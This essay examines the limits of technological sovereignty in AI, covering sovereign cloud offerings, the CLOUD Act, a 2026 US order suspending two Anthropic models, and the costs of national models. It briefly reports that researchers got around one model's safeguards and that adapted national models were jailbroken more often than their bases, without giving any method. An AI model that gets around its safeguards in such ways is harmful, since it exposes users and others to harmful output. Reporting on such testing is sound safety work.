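# Critiques and limits of technological sovereignty in AI

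## What technological sovereignty means when applied to AI

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain, use and govern the technology it considers essential without another state's permission. Governments that apply the idea to artificial intelligence usually speak of "sovereign AI", which means government-backed computing, models or data meant to give a country more control over AI. About one country in three now has such a project, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of these projects.

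The worry behind these projects is older than the current AI boom. *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* (March and Schieferdecker, 2021) traces the recent European debate to Edward Snowden's revelations of foreign surveillance, the dispute over Huawei equipment in 5G networks, and the shortages of masks and vaccines during the pandemic. According to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), the phrase "sovereign AI" gained ground from about 2020 and became common after Jensen Huang, head of the American chip designer Nvidia, used it on an earnings call in November 2023. Huang has a commercial interest in the idea, since a country that builds its own AI infrastructure will probably buy Nvidia's chips.

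### The strong form and the weak form

People who argue about sovereign AI often mean different things by it. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines strong AI sovereignty as relying solely on domestic sources for everything AI needs, from data and computing to talent and energy. This definition leaves unclear how good those sources must be. Dale thinks that China is arguably the only country to qualify, because it has domestic firms at every level, but some of those firms make equipment well behind the best available.

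The weak form of technological sovereignty is the ability to choose among suppliers, switch between them, and keep working if one cuts off service. Frazier's version requires only that the foreigners who control part of the system be trusted allies, which seems too loose. Frazier's article describes a US rule of January 2025 that sorted the world into three tiers for access to American AI chips, with caps for most countries. The US revoked the rule that May, but a country that had relied on goodwill would have had little to fall back on.

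Much of the serious literature on technological sovereignty defends something close to the weak form. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), a position paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, argues that a state should be able to develop critical technologies or buy them abroad "without one-sided structural dependency". It rejects autarky and proposes a procedure for deciding when sovereignty is worth pursuing. An analyst first asks whether a technology is indispensable and whether some shock could threaten access to it, then what function it serves and whether a substitute would do. The analyst next chooses the territory to consider, which for Germany, according to the paper, is normally the EU. The last step is to assess what the state can make itself and how secure the rest of its supply is. Applied to AI, this procedure could give different answers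 for a military intelligence system and a chatbot on a municipal website.

March and Schieferdecker add that this kind of sovereignty comes in degrees, whereas some legal theorists treat a state as either sovereign or not. A state's practical abilities can grow or shrink, and they matter more than its legal status when a supplier withdraws. A later paper, *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2023), takes a position between naive globalism and near autarky. Techno-globalists and techno-nationalists had a similar dispute in the 1980s.

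The weak form of sovereignty is still difficult to achieve. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a government leaving a cloud provider may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities, rebuild any models it has customised, and retrain its staff. A government can have full legal authority over a public service and still be unable to change the supplier without interrupting it.

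A criticism that refutes the strong form of technological sovereignty may not refute the weak one. Even if no country can make all its own chips, for example, a hospital might still be able to keep its diagnostic software running for a year after a foreign supplier withdrew.

### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, together called the "AI stack". *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (Global Governance Institute, 2026) recounts Huang's description of a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Counting data as a sixth layer is useful because governments fund it separately.

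Energy is the most local layer. Data centres draw on a country's own grid or its neighbours', and the main obstacles are slow permits and crowded transmission lines. The equipment depends more on foreign supply. According to figures compiled in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces 98% of the world's primary gallium.

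Producing AI chips involves companies in several countries. The largest designers of specialised AI chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China, according to *AI chip sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Most designers do not manufacture their own chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips. It depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that can supply the machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

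Data centres house the chips, and cloud companies rent out the computing. The biggest of these companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together took 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Ownership of AI chips is similarly concentrated. Those three companies plus Meta and Oracle increased their combined share from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

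Data means the text, images and records a model learns from. Large internet platforms, mostly American and Chinese, hold much of it, though governments have their own archives and public records. English dominates the usual training collections.

Models are the layer that most people picture when they hear "AI". A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it responds to an input. In training, the developer feeds the model a vast quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. SK Telecom spent about 73 days on the main training run of A.X K1, a Korean government-backed model with 519 billion parameters, and used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes little computing, but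 a service needs computing for inference as long as people use it.

The remaining term, "open-weight", describes a model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and adapt, usually by fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on chosen material such as local-language documents. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. The difference matters for the weak form of sovereignty. A supplier can end access to a closed model overnight, and in June 2026 two leading closed models became unavailable worldwide after a US order. Nobody can switch off a copy already on a ministry's own computers, although the ministry still needs working chips and has no guarantee of a newer version. American and Chinese companies make nearly all the top-ranked models, both open-weight and closed.

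Applications, finally, are the products that people use, such as a tool that summarises medical notes. Their makers are spread across the world. Tanner and colleagues think applications are where most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty, though an application inherits the dependencies of whatever it is built on.

### Why governments want sovereign AI

CNAS groups governments' motives under security, the economy, culture and autonomy. Other authors group them differently, but these four categories cover most of what advocates argue.

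The most familiar argument for technological sovereignty in AI is security. A defence ministry that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud has to worry about leaks and remote interference, and few governments would want an adversary's software managing their power grid. The worry now extends to friendly suppliers. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, reports that middle powers are increasingly concerned about the legal risk of relying on foreign providers, especially American ones, because the providers' own governments may be able to make demands of them.

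People who advocate technological sovereignty on economic grounds fear that their countries will pay for AI while the profits and skilled jobs go elsewhere. In Europe, a group of technology executives called EuroStack has pressed this point. The Centre for European Reform (2026) distinguishes their aim of capturing more of the value for European firms and workers from the more defensive aim of managing risk. The EU's recent proposals include both aims, but a measure can serve one without serving the other. For example, buying from two competing foreign suppliers reduces risk but does nothing for European industry.

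Language and culture give smaller countries their own reason to seek sovereignty in AI. Frazier notes that AI systems work markedly worse for speakers of Arabic, Thai or Punjabi than for English speakers. A commercial developer may have little incentive to fix this for a small market. Singapore put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly to avoid what its makers saw as a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan wanted its TAIDE model as a counterweight to Chinese models that must respect "core socialist" values.

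Autonomy is a broader goal than security, because its advocates want their government to be free to set its own rules and foreign policy without having to consider how the United States or China might use control of the technology in response. Tanner and colleagues, who criticize full sovereignty, grant that recent American conduct, including tariffs and threats against a close partner over Greenland, has strengthened this case. They also describe a related hope that countries with some AI industry of their own will be taken more seriously when governments negotiate international rules.

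These motives do not all call for the same policy. A country that mainly wants a model that works well in Thai or Estonian may be well served by adapting an open-weight model on imported chips. Security requires certain systems to keep working if foreign suppliers cut off access, which is the weak form of sovereignty applied to a short list of uses. The economic aim doesn't strictly require either form, since a national data centre can lose money and a firm that builds on foreign models can be very profitable. Only autonomy, interpreted very broadly, favours self-sufficiency. It would help if governments specified which of these aims they were funding, but Tech Policy Press' *What sovereign AI budgets actually buy* includes the complaint that they often don't.

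### The scale of the movement

The CNAS index, updated in August 2026, is the best available count of sovereign AI projects. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. A data centre that Microsoft builds abroad purely for commercial reasons should not qualify. CNAS counts 185 projects (184 in its accompanying commentary) across 67 countries and the European Union, up from one in January 2023.

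Infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, makes up 59% of the projects, while models account for 32% and data for only 9%. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80% of the 41 projects that governments started in the first half of 2026. Most countries are doing rather little. Two-fifths of those in the index back a single project, and only a handful, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, run programmes in all three categories. Few governments are therefore attempting the strong form, and most projects involve foreign partners.

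Investment is more concentrated than activity. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Other countries rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars each in total.

The disclosed totals from CNAS combine stated intentions, signed contracts, approved budgets and actual spending, and its sources don't consistently separate them. Announced sums can be much larger than the public money committed. When the EU announced €200 billion for AI under its InvestAI initiative in 2025, Dale described €50 billion of it as public funds and the rest as private commitments. The essay *Stop funding national champions fund benchmarks*, which is hostile to such programmes, puts the committed public money at about €7 billion, much of it relabelled from an existing supercomputing scheme. The project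 counts are probably a more reliable guide to the movement's breadth than the dollar figures are to its size.

Any such index is also limited because it counts only things that governments build. A contract that lets a ministry leave its cloud provider within ninety days, or a tested plan for running a tax system on a backup model, would considerably increase sovereignty in the weak sense without raising the total. Tran makes the general point that an inventory of national assets does not show who could change course if circumstances changed.

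### The objections

One of critics' three main charges is that sovereignty in AI is unattainable. Tanner and colleagues, the main proponents of this view discussed here, write for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They call full-stack sovereignty "structurally infeasible for almost any country" and recommend managed interdependence, which means accepting some foreign dependencies while limiting those that would do the most harm if cut off. They are criticising the strong form of sovereignty, and managed interdependence is close to the weak form. Both institutions disclose donations from large American technology companies and say that donors do not influence their findings.

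Some critics also call sovereign AI wasteful. BCG, the consulting firm, warns that a country that spends a lot on today's computing-heavy language models could face huge losses if the technology changes direction. It would prefer governments to fund the use of AI across the economy. TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says* describes BCG's favoured example, a South Korean scheme that gives smaller businesses vouchers for AI tools.

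The last criticism is that much sovereign AI is not actually sovereign. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), from Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, criticizes the "sovereign clouds" that American companies now sell in Europe. It calls them "digital sovereignty washing", which means marketing a service as sovereign when a foreign company or government keeps decisive control over it. Unlike the other two criticisms, this one comes from supporters of sovereignty. Clingendael wants Europe to run more of its own infrastructure, preferably on open-source software.

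## Foreign control of chips, clouds and models, and the charge of "sovereignty washing"

A government that rents computing from an American cloud company can instead build a data centre at home, where local staff run the machines and local courts decide who may search them. But the data centre will need thousands of AI chips, most likely Nvidia's, along with servers, networking equipment and software. CNAS argues that such a project only shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

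A cloud provider can suspend an account almost immediately, but a chip designer has no easy way to stop chips that are already running in someone else's building. A chip embargo therefore hurts mainly when the owner wants to expand or replace them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that Kazakhstan faced long delays in buying its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia chips. Switching to AMD or Intel chips is also difficult because it would mean rewriting a lot of code. A national data centre can thus protect a country against a sudden cut-off for as long as the hardware lasts, which is useful but well short of independence.

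### How many projects have foreign partners

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the true share is probably higher because some entries don't specify any chips. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", one of the more expensive projects, has a budget of $3.54 billion. Oracle operates it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and Deloitte is implementing it. Of the 25 model projects that name the existing model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama.

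The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner, however, has risen from 31% to 37% since CNAS launched the index in April 2026, and these projects make up about half of the new ones since January. Governments may be relying more on domestic firms, disclosing less, or announcing projects before choosing suppliers.

The figure is hard to interpret because a project can have no foreign partner and still depend on a foreign supplier. CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, the Korean model, but SK Telecom trained it on Nvidia chips that it bought itself. For 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish computing centre for health research, the listed partners are all Spanish or EU bodies, but the entry doesn't list the chips the centre will use.

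### What companies sell as sovereign

In their July 2026 survey, Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed the flagship offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, and looked less systematically at smaller firms around the world. For the five large companies, they counted only initiatives that met set criteria, such as Nvidia projects that the company or its partners explicitly called "AI factories". They worked mainly from company announcements, so the survey is a better guide to what companies promise than to how their products would perform in a crisis. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one author consults for Google. Meinhardt and colleagues say they worked independently, and their conclusions do not especially favour the donors.

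Nvidia has turned Huang's promotion of "sovereign AI" into a large business, according to the survey. Huang made the case for it at conferences in Paris and Dubai, and Nvidia launched its sovereignty programme in February 2024. By June 2026 the company had led or supported AI factories, which are ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Buyers may be right to worry about dependence, but Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to check whether its product reduces it.

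Buying from a smaller or local firm helps less than one might expect, because all the smaller companies the survey discusses have notable foreign dependencies. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, relies on Nvidia chips. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, these firms use "sovereign" to describe where a system runs and whose law governs it, rather than who made the parts. This use is reasonable if the customer understands it.

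### Who controls a sovereign cloud

The large cloud companies sell three kinds of sovereign cloud, which give customers very different amounts of control.

In a hyperscaler-operated cloud, the American company owns and runs everything. The customer gets software controls that keep data within a chosen territory and, in some versions, limit what the provider can read. For example, Microsoft lets customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud hold their encryption keys outside its systems. US law still applies to the provider. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that such an order is possible. If either company lost and complied, its service would stop, and customers would have only the copies and backup systems they had kept elsewhere.

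In a partner-operated cloud, a local company runs American technology. Thales, the French defence group, holds a majority of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, while Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS with no vote or veto, and Microsoft says it has no stake in Bleu and no operational control over it. French and EU law govern both operators, so American authorities would have no obvious company to order to hand over data. S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security qualification, in December 2025. If its American supplier were cut off, a partner-operated cloud could probably keep running for some time, but without new features and security fixes from that supplier.

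AWS's arrangement falls between these two. Its European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, is physically separate from the rest of its network and run by staff who live in the EU. AWS owns it through German subsidiaries. AWS says the cloud would keep working even if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. That would help if someone cut the undersea cables, but it is less reassuring against a legal order to the parent company. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the arrangement offers weaker legal protection than the partner-operated clouds do.

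The last kind is a disconnected cloud, which runs in the customer's building or another secure site, sometimes with no internet connection. Local staff with security clearance operate it. The vendor remains subject to US law and still owns its software, but it can't hand over data it has no access to. The system should keep working after a cut-off until it needs a repair or an update. Customers are mostly defence and intelligence agencies, and many details are secret. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

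The charge of sovereignty washing is strongest where a company presents control over data as protection against a cut-off in service. In *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, Sukumar (2025) explains that American companies designed their early sovereign clouds, from about 2020, largely to help customers comply with European privacy rules, and many of the features did help. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the companies offered upgraded versions in response to fears that the US government might make them withdraw service, but storing data in Europe does little to prevent that. Sukumar also worries that the more isolated products may encourage governments in developing countries to seek control over the internet's basic infrastructure.

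Meinhardt and colleagues accept that the charge has some merit, but they credit the companies with real gains. Most of the initiatives help keep government records and citizens' data in the country, and many give local developers their first access to advanced chips. These benefits matter to a university that couldn't previously train a model, even if its supplier is still American. Meinhardt and colleagues object that customers may become more dependent as they adopt more of one company's products. They also note that a supplier can withdraw for its own commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data-centre project in the United Kingdom.

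### The CLOUD Act and the French hearings

Much of the European argument concerns the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in March 2018. ActuIA, a French AI news site, explains that the law allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad. The law deals with access to data, so an order to stop serving a customer would need another legal basis, such as sanctions or export controls.

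On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the questioning covered data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that serves French schools and town halls. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without explicit authorisation, Carniaux replied under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee that" (translated in it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*).

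The Sénat inquiry's summary report, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, strongly criticises the government for hosting France's national health-data platform with Microsoft. The health ministry said that no other provider met all its requirements. Documents given to the senators suggested that a French alternative was secure enough but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years, but it was still the host six years after the launch, and nobody had carried out the plan for leaving. The senators were worried about American law, but the French state had created much of this dependence itself by choosing the quicker option and then not following through on its exit.

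The companies gave their side at a National Assembly hearing on 13 May 2026, also under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, saying that the CLOUD Act doesn't permit bulk access. To obtain the content of a customer's files, US authorities need a judge to find probable cause that they contain evidence of a specific serious crime. De Bilbao said Microsoft contests such requests in court and has never handed over data from a European public administration. It had one case involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. De Bilbao also pointed out that the EU has adopted a comparable rule, under which an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it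 is stored.

Both companies also emphasised encryption, since a provider without the key can hand over only unreadable files. This protects stored archives better than it protects data used by AI, because a model usually needs the unencrypted text of a document to summarise it. The customer must therefore also trust whatever protects the data during processing.

But the deputies were asking whether the companies would have to comply if a US court upheld a request and no appeals remained. Google's representative said it obeys judges wherever it operates. Microsoft and AWS pointed again to their records and technical safeguards, and the committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took that as a yes. Philippe Latombe, the committee's chair, doubted that the companies could publish complete counts of American requests when some are secret.

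The two sides' claims were mostly compatible. If the companies' figures are right, the US government very rarely obtains European public data this way, but Carniaux's answer means no one can promise it never will. A town hall could reasonably accept that risk for its staff calendar but refuse it for medical records.

### The EU's proposed cloud rules

Sellers currently decide largely for themselves what "sovereign" means. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would set a common standard. It would create four assurance levels for sovereign cloud services and require public buyers to use services that meet a minimum level, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026). Public buyers would also have to consider how much value a purchase adds within the EU.

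According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary, the proposal was at first reading in mid-June 2026 and still needs approval from both Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Providers would qualify through self-assessment or an independent audit. If they can assess themselves at the levels public bodies use most, the rules may do little to prevent sovereignty washing.

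### The order of June 2026

Nine days after the Commission made its proposal, the US government showed that it could cut off a model as well as chips. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

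On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

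A second letter, on 26 June, partly reversed the order by removing the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's central passage. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to get access. Fable remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made further commitments to the government, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

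The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

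If the department's interpretation stands, a foreign government can't protect its access to a closed American model by hosting it domestically. The licence requirement depends on who uses the model, wherever the servers are. Customers who used Fable through AWS, Google or Microsoft lost access along with everyone else.

Many European politicians saw the order as confirmation of their fears. Latombe, who had questioned the cloud companies a month earlier, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the French far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States.

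Christakis disagreed within days in *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When they decided to compel the company, export control was the strongest tool immediately available, and export control law distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Americans also lost access to the models, which would be unlikely if the measure were aimed at Europe. Christakis still criticised the secrecy of the process and the use of nationality as a test of danger, since it excluded a French expert defending a hospital network but not an American criminal.

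This argument is persuasive about the motive for the original order, but the later exemptions complicate it. The organisations that regained Mythos on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. Washington may not have intended to put allies at a disadvantage, but their cyber-defenders had to wait longer. The motive also matters less to someone planning a public service than to a diplomat. Good relations with Washington might protect a country from a deliberate attack on its access, but would do little against an emergency measure that affects every foreigner at once.

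The order came from a friendly government and took effect the same day. This confirms the critics' point that a country can own its data centre and still lose what runs inside it, but it also makes their advice to live with dependence harder to accept. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the episode taught governments and businesses abroad to treat reliance on American AI as a risk. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as free of borders, and a Japanese lab promoted its own as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order, but that can be true only of the marketing and perhaps the timing, since such models take longer than a day to develop. A European ministry that switched to a Chinese model would acquire a new foreign dependence,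 although it could keep running the copy it had downloaded.

The damage was also limited, because Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks and customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. A ministry that had already tested its software on a second model would have had little disruption in June. The episode is therefore a strong argument for having a fallback, but a weaker one for building a national rival to Fable.

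## The cost of training a national model and the option of adapting an open one

A national rival to Fable would cost far more than the sums people usually quote for training a model. Those sums mostly cover the final training run, which produces the released version. Before that run, a developer pays for smaller experiments, failed attempts, artificial training text and models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Their central estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, are about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. The estimates are rough, because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost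 of each run from the size of the model and assumed chip prices.

A country that starts late might be able to skip much of the experimentation by copying what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai also trails the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies to compare, it's hard to say how much experimentation a latecomer can avoid.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit at the frontier, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Electricity is a small part of these costs, but a country may wait years for the power supply and cooling. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute roughly half to two-thirds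 of the cost of developing a model to hardware and a quarter to half to research staff, who are scarce and can usually earn more at a private company.

### Keeping up with the frontier

An older Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a faster rate, a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. If a government matched a leading developer's budget today and then held its own budget flat, after two years the developer would be spending 5.8 times as much as the government at the slower rate (2.4 × 2.4) and 12.3 times as much at the faster one (3.5 × 3.5).

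Those rates no longer hold for final training runs, which have grown less steadily since. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. But companies' total spending on computing has kept climbing. Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly quadrupling each year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and tripling at OpenAI. If training costs rose at those rates, the flat budget would cover only 6% or 11% of them after two years. The companies' totals include the cost of serving customers, so they may exaggerate how fast a government would have to raise its spending on training.

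A government needs much less computing to train a national model if it is willing to stay a few years behind the leading ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research from 2024 which found that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a government could match today's best model with an eighth of the computing after two years, or a sixty-fourth after four. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but it would be longer if the government's engineers didn't know the newer methods.

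Matching the best models thus becomes harder for any country with a fixed budget, while matching older ones becomes affordable. Whether an older model is enough depends on the use. It can draft replies to letters about parking permits just as well after a better model is released, but a team defending a power grid with it may face attackers who use the better one.

### What smaller national models cost

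Most governments that train their own models work far below the frontier, where training costs much less. SK Telecom's main training run for A.X K1 used 1,024 to 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for an older Nvidia chip, the run would cost about $3 million to $8 million.

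This leaves out the staff, the data, the earlier experiments and the later training that turned the raw model into a usable assistant. If the main run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the computing alone would cost between $12 million and $84 million. SK Telecom also bought its chips outright, which took more money up front.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) collects training figures for many other models. The table compares some of them with the estimate for A.X K1. The comparison is approximate because the chips differ.

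| Model | Method | Parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch | 70 billion | About 6 million |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | From scratch | 671 billion | 2.8 million |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | From scratch | 519 billion | 1.8 to 2.7 million |
| SEA-LION v3 (Singapore) | Adapting Llama | 70 billion | About 76,000 |
| SEA-LION, small version | Adapting Google's Gemma | 9 billion | 1,350 |

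A.X K1 has seven times as many parameters as Apertus but took less computing to train, mainly because it uses only 33 billion of them at a time and was trained on about two-thirds as much text. The difference between training and adapting a model is larger. Singapore adapted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with about one-eightieth of the computing Switzerland used to train Apertus, which is the same size.

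Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus or SEA-LION, warn that newcomers underestimate the software needed to run thousands of chips together. Good software can double the efficiency of training, but a government can't easily buy it. Hardware failures add to the cost. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model.

### How well national models perform

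Even a cheap national model is a waste if a foreign one serves people better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Seoul National University, tested the common belief that a home-grown model understands its own country best. The researchers gave ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages (English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian). Most came from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not a major holiday of the Joseon dynasty.

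OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 87.6% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 71.7% for HyperClovaX, a model from the Korean company Naver. In Thai, GPT-4o scored 72.7% and the Thai model Typhoon 45.8%, although the questions came from a set that Typhoon's developers had published. The exception was Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 85.3% and GPT-4o 81.7%.

Some of these comparisons are uneven because Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters. But Typhoon also did slightly worse in Thai than the Llama model it was built on, so the local training doesn't seem to have helped on this test. HyperClovaX is better evidence for national models. It beat the large French and Chinese models by more than 14 percentage points in Korean, and native speakers rated it about level with GPT-4o for fluency. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to questions about Korean customs, but thought HyperClovaX was better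 at continuing a Korean novel in a culturally fitting way. The study had only 15 raters across all six languages, so small differences in their ratings mean little.

Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and succeeded two to three times as often with Typhoon and a Nordic model as with the Llama model both were built on. A government that adapts an open model therefore has to test the model's safeguards again.

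The models in the study date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about what South Korea or anyone else can build now. The CNAS entry for A.X K1 names a government agency as the benchmark evaluator but lists no scores, and the model's parameter count is a poor measure of its quality. CNAS judges that all the government-backed models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

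A model can lag behind the best models and still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS, the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton needed a model it could run itself, so a stronger closed model on a foreign company's servers may not have been an alternative. But Switzerland may not have needed to train Apertus to get this result, because Ticino might have done as well by fine-tuning another open-weight model.

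Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* that a country can have local control without training a model from scratch. They built an alternative to the chatbot on Portugal's gov.pt website. A large technology company supplies the existing chatbot, which answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. Their version runs on local machines and uses Gervásio, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training in Portuguese. It searches the government's web pages, then gives the model the most relevant ones along with the question.

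On direct questions, the local system scored 4.14 out of 5 and the commercial one 4.02. On longer, more conversational questions, the scores were 3.97 and 4.01. The search improved the local system's score more than the Portuguese training did. On direct questions, plain Llama scored 3.29, Gervásio without the search 3.53, and Gervásio with it 4.14. Another Llama model assigned the scores by comparing each answer with a reference answer, and it may have favoured answers from a related model. The local system also refused to answer 6% of the questions it should have answered.

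Speed was a bigger weakness. With ten chips serving 100 people at once, the local system typically took 23 seconds to produce a short answer, and with 500 people it took a minute. More chips would help, and Branco and colleagues think the cost is well within a government agency's reach, though they describe only the hardware and don't price the whole service. The experiment supports their claim for a narrow task where the system has good official documents to search, and a lot of government work is of this kind.

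### Whether to build, buy or adapt

Lu and colleagues offer governments a framework for choosing between buying access to a commercial model, building one (from scratch or on an open base), and combining the two. They suggest weighing control, security, cost, available skills, fit with local language and law, and the likely effect on the domestic economy. They also ask whether people will use the result, since citizens can easily go back to a commercial chatbot. A government can buy a model for routine work and build one for sensitive work, and it should revisit the choice when prices or open models change.

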